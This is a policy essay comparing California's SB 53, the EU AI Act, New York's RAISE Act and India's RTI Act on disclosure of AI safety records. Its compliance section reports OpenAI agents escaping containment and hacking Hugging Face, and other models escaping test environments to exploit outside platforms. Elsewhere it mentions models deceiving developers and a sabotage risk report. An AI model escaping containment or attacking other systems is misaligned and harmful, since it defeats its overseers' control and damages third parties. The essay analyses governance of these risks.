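Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and secures its model weights. It must follow the framework and review it every year. It may change the framework, but must publish and justify any material change within thirty days. According to the committee analysis on the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's website, the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of more than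 fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can contain all of this, so Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to create a new kind of document. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, which would not help anyone judge whether the model was safe.

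California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, which gives a court or regulator something to check. But the statute requires only a summary of the test results. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of the summary has not redacted anything, so it does not have to mention or justify the omission unless leaving the result out makes the summary materially false or misleading.

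The EU divides its duties between the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer that signs the code sends its safety framework and model reports to the EU AI Office, and publishes summaries of them if other people need these to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards from the summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it may show that it does in another way.

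So European officials receive more information than Californian ones, but the Californian public has a firmer right to published risk summaries. The penalties differ much more. At OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, a $1 million fine in California equals ten and a half minutes of sales, while the EU maximum of 3% would be about $1.5 billion.

New York's amended Act gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the Department of Financial Services, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore write more precise rules than those in California's statute, which leaves so much to the developer. Under the New York Act, developers must file disclosures with the state as well as publish documents, the law firm Davis Polk explains.

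### Dates and federal pre-emption

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the delay as giving developers more time to prepare. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, but it did not propose changing the start date of the general-purpose duties.

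The US government may still try to override the state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Congress would have to override the statute, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

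California's legislators prepared for this in three ways. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, so that developers need not report twice. A third provision, which has received less attention, says the Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A Pentagon contract that barred a developer from publishing certain test results could therefore override the state's requirement to publish them. A drafter elsewhere might limit such a clause to classified information, because otherwise a developer and a federal customer could use a contract to avoid the law.

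### Compliance so far

SB 53 did not cover one large incident in its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The state concluded that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains that conclusion. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody does not clearly meet any of these conditions. By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates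 AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the same hack was reportable in the EU, though future incidents may not be.

Near-misses are often the most useful incidents to learn from because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. A law that requires reporting only after an injury loses most of that benefit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the hack.

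California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated the hack anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, claiming that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He probably would not have subpoenaed OpenAI if its published documents had contained what he needed. Members of the public also wanted some of these details but had no power to subpoena the company.

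OpenAI had committed to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI did not do so for its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers the complaint. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, which SB 53 makes punishable. But only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could only complain.

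Publication still helped in this episode. Because OpenAI's promise was public, an outside group could compare it with what the company released. Nobody outside government can make the same comparison for the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The office's annual public report will cover only incidents, because SB 53 does not require a similar report on these summaries.

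California may soon require more. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that it set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and widen incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Most of these probably did not have to be reported under SB 53 either, unless they injured someone.

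### Which duties follow the developer

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quoted the article as saying that many used "considerably less" and pointed to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The clarification matters because SB 53 also counts that stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's wording did not rule out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, had used more.

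Most of these Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic may still have duties for them, depending on how each provision is worded.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Publish basic facts at release | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
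| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Frontier models; optional for others |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Protect employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | Any foundation model |

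Only the last duty, protecting whistleblowers, is tied fully to the developer rather than to its frontier models. It is in a separate part of the Act, where "catastrophic risk" covers risks from any foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model, Alpha, with 3 × 10^26 operations, which makes the company a large frontier developer under SB 53. A year later, better methods let the company train a more capable model, Beta, with only 8 × 10^25. The company must still keep a framework for Alpha, and it may not punish a safety employee who warns the Attorney General that Beta could cause a catastrophe. But it can release Beta without publishing any risk assessment. If Beta injures someone, SB 53 does not require a report. Even a false statement about Beta's catastrophic risks would not break SB 53's rule on false statements,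 though it might break other laws.

If the company then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune Beta, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and Beta becomes a frontier model, because SB 53 adds later training to the original run. The law is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Much of Beta's ability might come from Alpha, but SB 53 does not expressly count the operations used to train Alpha or generate its outputs. The EU's lawmakers addressed part of this in the AI Act's preamble, which counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

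The gap matters less for now because Anthropic publishes system cards for its models whether or not the law requires them. But a developer that publishes voluntarily can stop, or leave out the worst results, without violating California's publication requirement.

### Why thresholds miss models

California legislators had good reasons to use computing power as a threshold in SB 53. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before starting it, so it knows whether the law will apply. A numerical threshold also leaves less room for dispute than the tests of funding and control in India's RTI Act. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the thresholds with keeping the law's scope clear, but says the definition of a frontier model needs work.

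The number of operations measures how much computation a developer used, not what the resulting model can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted this problem in October 2025, when outside analysts thought that only a few models had passed the threshold. It expected other big laboratories to pass it soon but warned that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the threshold, a warning that Kaplan's figures support.

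The computing threshold can become outdated quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in one year would take 10^26 the next. It would then fall outside SB 53, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so a model of the same ability would stay above it for about two more years. After that, the Commission could still designate the model, while California would have to wait for its legislature to act.

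A cost threshold would have the same weakness. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes some 69 million chip-hours. India's IT ministry gave the world price as $2.30 to $3 an hour, so the run would cost between $160 million and $210 million. New York's original test would have covered that run, but not if the price of chip time fell below about $1.44 an hour.

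These laws select companies on a very different basis from a test of public funding. Sarvam's 18 million subsidised chip-hours amount to at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If Sarvam had used all of them on one model, the model would have been above the European threshold but well below the Californian one. The Indian developers with the strongest claim to be public bodies are therefore unlikely to count as frontier developers under California's SB 53. OpenAI is far from being a public body, yet its revenue is a hundred times what SB 53 requires.

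Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model but have no sales. It would owe only the basic report and the other duties that apply to all frontier developers. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, which delays the additional duties for a fast-growing company.

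Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models are covered. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish the number of operations it used, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. A journalist who found no risk report for a model could not know whether the developer had broken the law or the model was too small to be covered.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. One criterion is whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, its first review will consider only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures. The department can also consider recent evidence that it finds itself, but it can only recommend a change, which the legislature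 must then enact.

A threshold could instead measure what a model can do. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Loss tracks ability more directly than the number of operations does. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer would also not know a model's loss before training it, and so could not be sure in advance whether the law applied.

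The easiest fix is to keep using the computing threshold to identify developers but not to select models. Once a company has trained one frontier model, it would have to publish risk assessments and report incidents for every general-purpose model it releases. SB 53's whistleblower rules already have this structure, so legislators could reuse their wording. A large company would then have to write a catastrophe assessment even for a tiny translation model, but the law could allow a one-page report for any model that the developer shows to be clearly less capable than one it has already assessed. The fix would not cover a newcomer that had never trained a frontier model, so the law would also need a power to designate developers, like the EU's power to designate models.

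### What a right to request would add

Much of a right to request records would duplicate what SB 53 already provides. The law requires developers to publish their frameworks, release dates and summaries of risk assessments on their websites, so nobody needs to request them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy, and publication does this with less work than thousands of separate requests. A developer should be able to answer a request for a published document with a link.

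A request would add most by reaching information that companies don't publish. SB 53 gives readers a summary of the results, while a request could obtain the full evaluation report or the transcripts behind a surprising percentage. It could also cover a model below the computing threshold or an incident in which nobody was hurt, if the legislature defined safety records without using SB 53's narrow terms. And it would let someone other than the Attorney General start the process. For example, the Midas Project could ask OpenAI for the risk assessments that the group says are missing, though a request would produce nothing if OpenAI never wrote them.

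A request would be less useful for material whose disclosure is genuinely dangerous or commercially damaging. Someone who requested the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment would meet the same objection, that it could help competitors, but a tribunal rather than Anthropic would decide whether the objection was justified.

South Africa's need requirement would limit the burden on developers, but it would exclude many of the people best able to use the records. Hugging Face could probably name a right that OpenAI's logs would help it protect, but a statistician who suspected an error in a system card could not. India's rule would let both the statistician and every competitor request the records.

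A law could use both rules for different records. Anyone could request a record that a published safety document cites or summarises, because the developer has already relied on it in public. Other safety records would be open to people who could show they needed them to protect a right. The statistician could obtain the results behind a published percentage, and Hugging Face could ask for logs that OpenAI had never mentioned.

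## Deciding which safety records to release and which to withhold

When a law covers a developer, or lets people get its records through a regulator, someone still has to review each document and decide what to release. Indian officials do this under sections 8 to 11 of the RTI Act. They ask whether an exemption applies, whether the public interest overrides it, whether they can redact the sensitive part, and whether they must hear from the affected company.

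### The order of decision

Suppose a developer has sent an Indian ministry a forty-page report on a model's safeguards. Most of it describes the tests and their results, but four pages explain how testers got past a safeguard, and an appendix names the testers. A citizen requests the whole report.

The officer begins with section 8(1), which lists ten exemptions. General sensitivity is not one of them, so the officer has to match particular passages to particular exemptions. Releasing the four pages might endanger lives, and the appendix contains personal information. The results are harder to withhold unless releasing them would help the developer's competitors.

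The officer then considers the public-interest override. Section 8(2) lets an authority release information under any of the ten exemptions if the public interest outweighs the harm, even if the Official Secrets Act would otherwise forbid it. The rule's weakness is the word "may", which lets a cautious official withhold the information anyway.

The exemptions for commercial information and for information held in trust each allow disclosure if the "competent authority" is satisfied that the public interest warrants it. Parliament defined that term as the Speaker, the Chief Justice, the President and other holders of high office. The definition does not clearly identify a competent authority for a regulator created by an ordinary statute. A law on AI testing should name the person who applies the override and require release when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in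 withholding.

If the four pages remain exempt, section 10 lets the officer remove them and release the other thirty-six. The officer must also name the decision-maker and cite the material behind any findings of fact. The People's Archive of Rural India's public guide, *Right to Information Act, 2005*, describes releasing the rest as a duty, but Parliament used "may" in section 10 too.

Hearing from the company is logically the last step, but in practice it starts early. The officer has five days to notify the company and must provisionally answer the other questions first. That is very little time to assess forty pages of technical testing. Refusing is easier, because an officer who plans to withhold everything does not have to notify anyone.

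Most of the exemptions also last twenty years, and those for national security, parliamentary privilege and cabinet papers can last longer. Twenty years may suit diplomatic files, but a trade secret about training an AI model could be worthless within two. A law on AI testing needs much shorter periods that vary by type of record.

### The exemptions that matter for AI testing

Section 8(1)(a) protects the state's security and its "strategic, scientific or economic interests", among other things. An official could use it to withhold tests of a model's ability to attack power grids. But section 8(1)(g) fits most dangerous test material better because it protects people directly, by covering information whose release would endanger anyone's life or physical safety.

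Courts have interpreted that exemption broadly. In a 2026 case about statements that seven people had given to federal investigators, the Delhi High Court quoted a Supreme Court precedent under which an authority may withhold information if it believes there is a "possibility of danger to physical safety". A developer could say that almost any red-team report meets this low threshold, so a law on AI testing should require the developer to explain how a reader could use each withheld passage to cause harm.

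Section 8(1)(d) exempts information such as commercial confidences and trade secrets only if disclosure would harm a third party's competitive position. Parliament defined "third party" to include a public authority, so a developer that was a public authority could probably claim the exemption for its own secrets.

The Act is inconsistent about trade secrets. Sections 8(1)(d) and 8(2) both allow release in the public interest, but section 11 excludes "trade or commercial secrets protected by law" from its balancing test. India has traditionally protected such secrets through contracts and court rulings rather than a dedicated statute, so it is hard to say which ones section 11 covers. If a new law copied all three provisions, developers would cite section 11 to withhold records that requesters sought under the other two.

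**Information held in trust.** Section 8(1)(e) exempts information held in a fiduciary relationship, in which one person must act for another's benefit, as a lawyer does for a client. The Reserve Bank of India claimed this exemption in *Mistry* and lost because it inspects banks on the public's behalf. An AI safety institute also works for the public, so promising to keep a developer's report private would not by itself make it the developer's fiduciary. The institute would do better to rely on the commercial exemption.

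The 2005 version of section 8(1)(j) exempted personal information only if it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if disclosing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, officials could release it in the larger public interest. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 cut the clause to "information which relates to personal information", a change that took effect in November 2025.

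As the government points out to critics, section 8(2) still allows release in the public interest, but an officer no longer has to show that disclosure would invade anyone's privacy before invoking the exemption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to examine challenges to the amendment by journalists and transparency campaigners, including Venkatesh Nayak. It referred the challenges to a larger bench and declined to suspend the amendment in the meantime. It does not appear to have ruled since.

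Safety records can contain personal information. Transcripts can include users' conversations, and risk assessments name the staff who approved them. Officials can usually remove the names of users and junior testers without making a record less useful, but the public has a good reason to know which executive approved a risky release. The 2005 wording of the Right to Information Act distinguished between these cases, and a law on AI testing should do the same.

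### Security bodies that are outside the Act

Section 24 exempts whole organisations from the Act, so officials at a listed body don't have to follow these steps. The central government lists the exempt intelligence and security organisations and can add to the list by notification. State governments can exempt their own. People can still request information about allegations of corruption and human-rights violations, though an information commission must approve the release of information about human-rights violations.

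Section 24's list of excluded bodies includes CERT-In, India's cyber incident agency. The section also excludes information that a listed body gives to the central government, so a requester cannot get around the exemption by asking a ministry for a report that CERT-In forwarded. The ordinary exemptions would apply to a copy that the developer sent directly to the ministry. Whether the public could get to read an incident report can therefore depend on who receives it from the developer, and a legislature that wants AI incidents to be open should have developers report them to a civilian regulator.

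The Supreme Court limited these exemptions in June 2026. The case concerned the Special Police Establishment of Madhya Pradesh, which investigates corruption for the state's ombudsman, the Lokayukta. In 2017 the agency registered a case against a police inspector, Kamta Prasad Mishra. He later requested records of how officials had decided in 2020 to allow his prosecution, according to Newswav's *Lokayukta Special Police not 'Intelligence and Security Organisation'*. The authorities refused because disclosure could impede the investigation or prosecution. The High Court ordered the records released, noting that the investigation was over and the police had filed charges.

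In *Special Police Establishment v. Kamta Prasad Mishra and Others* (2026), the judges had to decide whether an anti-corruption unit was an "intelligence and security" organisation. The state had exempted the unit from the Right to Information Act by a notification of August 2011. LiveLaw's *Lokayukta Special Police Not 'Intelligence & Security Organisation' Exempt From RTI Act* (2026) reports that the judges held it was not such an organisation. They struck down the notification as it applied to the unit, and Courtbook quotes them as calling the notification "excessive in nature". They did not consider its exemption for the state's economic offences bureau, which remains in force.

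A government cannot exempt a body merely by listing it. CERT-In's exemption would be harder to challenge than the anti-corruption unit's, because CERT-In's main job is cybersecurity and the central government can exempt any "intelligence or security" organisation. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other partners, would be much harder to describe that way.

### The American rule on business information

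The United States more strongly protects company information that an agency holds. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. For decades, most courts treated commercial or financial information as confidential only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or would make it harder for the government to get similar information in the future.

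The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received from customers using food stamps. After a trial, a judge found that publishing the figures would increase competition but would not cause substantial harm. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the figures were exempt anyway. It ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

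A separate 2016 law still requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they use an exemption. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York interpreted this to mean harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. This reading restores part of the old test, but not the requirement that the harm be substantial.

For AI testing, the American rule depends heavily on how the developer usually handles its records. If a company always keeps its red-team reports private and sends one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a promise of confidentiality, the report probably satisfies *Argus Leader*. Exemption 4 has no public-interest override, so a requester could not win by showing that the report revealed a danger to the public. In India the developer would have to show harm to its competitive position, and the requester could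 then argue that the danger outweighed that harm. The center's own test results are easier to obtain, but the center could withhold parts that revealed what the company had told it.

### Five safety records

The Indian sequence gives different results for different safety records. The table assumes that a law covers the developer and that a tribunal can read the full record.

| Record | Likely harm from full release | Public benefit | Form of release |
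|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of evaluation results | Small; rivals learn how capable the model is | Customers and researchers can compare models | Full, when the model comes out |
| Biological-risk test with its questions | Could teach dangerous methods and spoil the test | Experts can judge whether the test was any good | Public summary; questions to vetted reviewers only |
| Unpatched safeguard weakness | Attackers could use it | Pressure on the developer to fix it | Delayed |
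| Incident report | Could expose victims or disrupt an investigation | Others can prevent a repeat | Summary at once; most of the rest after a delay |
| Outside reviewer's findings | Supporting evidence may contain trade secrets | An independent check on the developer | Findings in full; sensitive evidence delayed or to vetted reviewers |

The summary of results is the easiest record to decide on. A developer might claim commercial confidence for the scores of an unreleased model, since rivals could learn from them what is coming. That claim is weak once the model is on sale, because anyone can then test it. The summary should include the number of attempts, the margin of error and any tests the developer abandoned, because a percentage alone can mislead.

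Publishing the questions and answers from a biological-risk test could reveal knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. It could also put them into the training data of later models, which might then score well by memorising the answers. The physical-safety exemption covers the weapons knowledge, and the public interest is unlikely to override it. But an official can separate the questions from the model's score, the broad subjects, the grading method and the human experts' scores.

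Readers could not tell from the summary whether the questions were hard enough. A low score on a hard test may be evidence of danger or of safety, depending on what the test measures, and a high score on an easy test could cause needless alarm. Biologists with security clearance could read the questions and publish their opinion of the test. The regulator should choose these biologists, because a developer that picks its own reviewers can avoid the strictest ones.

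Publishing an unpatched weakness would help attackers immediately, while the public would gain little from the technical details. Security researchers who find a weakness in ordinary software usually tell the company privately and publish after a set deadline, often 90 days. An AI law could begin the same way, with the regulator receiving the details at once.

The 90-day deadline needs an exception, because some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix, and the same attack may work on several companies' models. Developers also cannot recall models that people have downloaded. If the danger remained when the deadline arrived, a tribunal could let the developer withhold the technical details for longer. The developer would still have to publish a general description of the weakness, how serious it was and how long it had gone unfixed. Customers could then take precautions, and the developer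 would have a reason to act quickly.

Incident reports are the most useful records for other developers and possible victims. The obvious ground for withholding them is section 8(1)(h), which protects investigations and prosecutions. The Delhi High Court held in 2007 that the existence of an investigation does not by itself justify withholding a record, and that an authority must show how disclosure would impede the investigation. The High Court in Mishra's case went further and treated the end of the investigation as a reason for release.

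A developer should publish a short account of an incident within days, saying what the model did, what harm followed and whether the problem continues. The full report could follow once investigators no longer need secrecy, with users' names and any method of attack that still works removed. The victim may not want the public to know how its systems failed, so it should have the same right to be heard as the developer. But the victim's embarrassment alone should not keep the report secret.

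Who controls the wording matters most when an outside reviewer's findings are released. The summary of METR's tests in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card followed the usual arrangement, in which METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this process, but readers cannot tell which sentences changed. It would be better to let the developer propose cuts only to confidential facts and to leave the conclusions to the reviewer.

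A reviewer can also describe what a developer has redacted. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its review and published a summary of the company's case and of the redactions. This approach has little downside for the developer, but readers must trust the reviewer.

### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of this approach because its findings and the evidence it lacks both matter to public policy. METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and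 that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It explained that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep from other developers.

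The public version still contains enough detail for readers to see that its overall conclusion, that improvement became about twice as fast, is plausible but uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

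Readers can check much less about what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but some of the evidence for that guess is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing, although METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That may be the most important finding for a government, but outsiders cannot verify it. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

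*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Even METR therefore could not check the scores for those models, which came from Anthropic. These scores matter because the acceleration is less clear from public models alone.

Brinsa also describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

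On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that redacting the report "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

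Under the Indian sequence, a tribunal would probably find that the commercial exemption covers the algorithmic estimates, because a rival could use them to decide which research to copy. Anthropic's reason also concerns safety, since faster progress at every company could leave less time to make the models safe. A tribunal should take that argument seriously, but it should also consider that the argument suits a company that wants to keep its lead.

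The public interest in the evidence is strong as well. Legislators are considering limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and they need to know whether the acceleration is real and what might slow it. They already have METR's conclusions, so the tribunal would have to consider how much the underlying evidence would add. The evidence for the bottleneck analysis would add a great deal.

Severance would settle much of the disagreement. Suppose a secret measure of efficiency rose by three points per month before October 2025 and by six points per month afterwards. Anthropic could report that the rate had doubled without disclosing the measure, the scores or the method. This seems practical, because METR was able to publish the 1.97 figure while the private report stayed private.

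A tribunal could reasonably let Anthropic withhold the algorithmic details but require it to release a summary of the bottleneck analysis, and to release each forecast once the date it refers to has passed. The sentence about possibly exceeding a factor of two should have been public from the start. It contains no method a competitor could copy, and leaving it out made the published claim look more certain than the private one. Byrne's committee could read the remaining evidence in confidence if it had a secure way to do so.

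Some reports need far fewer cuts. In the pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The pilot dealt with a different subject, so this does not prove that Anthropic cut too much in November. A developer can also keep evidence from the public without redacting it. METR found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, but the report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. A law that regulated only redactions would not cover evidence left out of the document.

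### Whether disclosure makes companies write or test less

The most serious general objection to releasing safety records is that companies will respond by producing worse ones. An engineer who expects a journalist to read a memo may leave out a doubt or raise it by phone instead. A company may skip an optional test if a bad result would become public. The public could then learn less from the records, even with access to more of them.

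Governments have argued for decades that releasing their records discourages officials from writing frankly, but the evidence for this is weak. In 2012 the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed Britain's Freedom of Information Act and heard from senior figures who thought it had had this effect. The committee could not conclude with any certainty that it had. Researchers at University College London interviewed officials and found little sign of a general effect. Many officials thought having no record of a decision was riskier than having one released.

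India had a similar dispute in 2006, when the government tried to exclude most of the notes that officials write on files from disclosure. It dropped the plan after protests, and officials still make decisions by writing notes. But none of this evidence is conclusive, because no one can count the memos that were never written.

The evidence on the chilling effect is also mostly about civil servants, who need records to do their jobs and often have a legal duty to keep them. A company has more freedom to stop keeping them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Semafor does not attribute this to a fear of disclosure, so it is not an example of the chilling effect, but it shows that a developer can refuse a voluntary test. Bot Mutiny reports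 a similar concern at METR, which warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The risk is therefore greater for voluntary tests and informal notes than for records a company needs anyway. A developer cannot easily run a large training project without written results, and it must already consider that a court or an attorney general may demand them. California's subpoena of OpenAI, for example, did not depend on a public-records law. A right of public access would add to this existing pressure.

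A legislature can reduce the remaining risk by requiring the most important tests as well as written assessments. It could also let a company keep working notes, such as an engineer's early speculation, private for a few years. Any result the company relied on when it decided to release a model would be open to requests at once. This rule is better than South Africa's exception for preliminary tests, because a developer would find it hard to deny relying on the results behind its own release decision.

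American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA. To protect the people involved, staff remove details that would identify them, then put many of the reports in a public database. An AI law could likewise keep secret the name of an engineer who reported a failed safeguard but make public what went wrong.

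## Making the duty enforceable and timely

An order from the CIC binds a public authority, but it helps the requester only if it arrives while the record still matters and the authority obeys it. Indian requesters have had trouble with both late orders and authorities that don't comply.

### What the CIC can do about a refusal

The CIC can order release, and it has the powers of a civil court to summon officials and demand documents. Under Section 20 of the RTI Act, it can also fine the information officer personally, at Rs 250 for each day of delay up to Rs 25,000 (about $265), a limit reached after 100 days. Officers are liable if they miss the deadline without reasonable cause, refuse information in bad faith, knowingly give false or incomplete answers, or destroy a record that someone has requested. The CIC must recommend disciplinary action against officers who persistently do any of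 these things.

Officers have a right to be heard before the Central Information Commission fines them, which is fair but adds time. In *Ravindra Rai vs Comptroller & Auditor General* (2026), the commissioner heard the appeal on 31 August 2026 and held the hearing on a possible fine 81 days later.

The CIC can also make the authority itself pay compensation, with no upper limit. Satark Nagrik Sangathan's *Report Card of Information Commissions in India 2024-25* (2026), an annual study by a Delhi transparency group, describes an award of Rs 92,000 to Madhu, a woman with cerebral palsy. Officials had approved her disability pension in 2020 but did not start paying it until she appealed to the CIC. Her loss was easy to calculate. In another case, the Delhi High Court (2026) set aside an award because the CIC had not worked out the requester's specific loss. Someone who wanted a model's test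 results would struggle to put a figure on the harm of not getting them, so compensation would rarely help enforce a law on AI testing.

The CIC cannot punish contempt, so six political parties could ignore its 2013 order. It can fine individual officers but not an authority as a body, so there may be no one to fine if a ministry fails to publish what section 4 requires.

The CIC's powers also depend on which procedure a requester uses. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the CIC can order disclosure in an appeal but not in a complaint, which can lead only to a penalty. A public authority relied on that ruling when it challenged three CIC orders in the Delhi High Court (2026). A new law could make both remedies available through one procedure.

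### How often commissioners impose fines

Between July 2024 and June 2025, 23 of India's 29 information commissions reported fines in 1,252 cases, worth Rs 2.32 crore, according to a study by Satark Nagrik Sangathan. The 22 commissions that also reported how many cases they had decided imposed fines in 1.2% of them. The rate was much lower at the Central Information Commission, which imposed fines in 33 of the 18,931 cases it decided, or 0.17%, according to a shorter version of the study, *Report Card on the Performance of Information Commissions in India, 2024-25* (2025). Its average fine was just under Rs 10,000.

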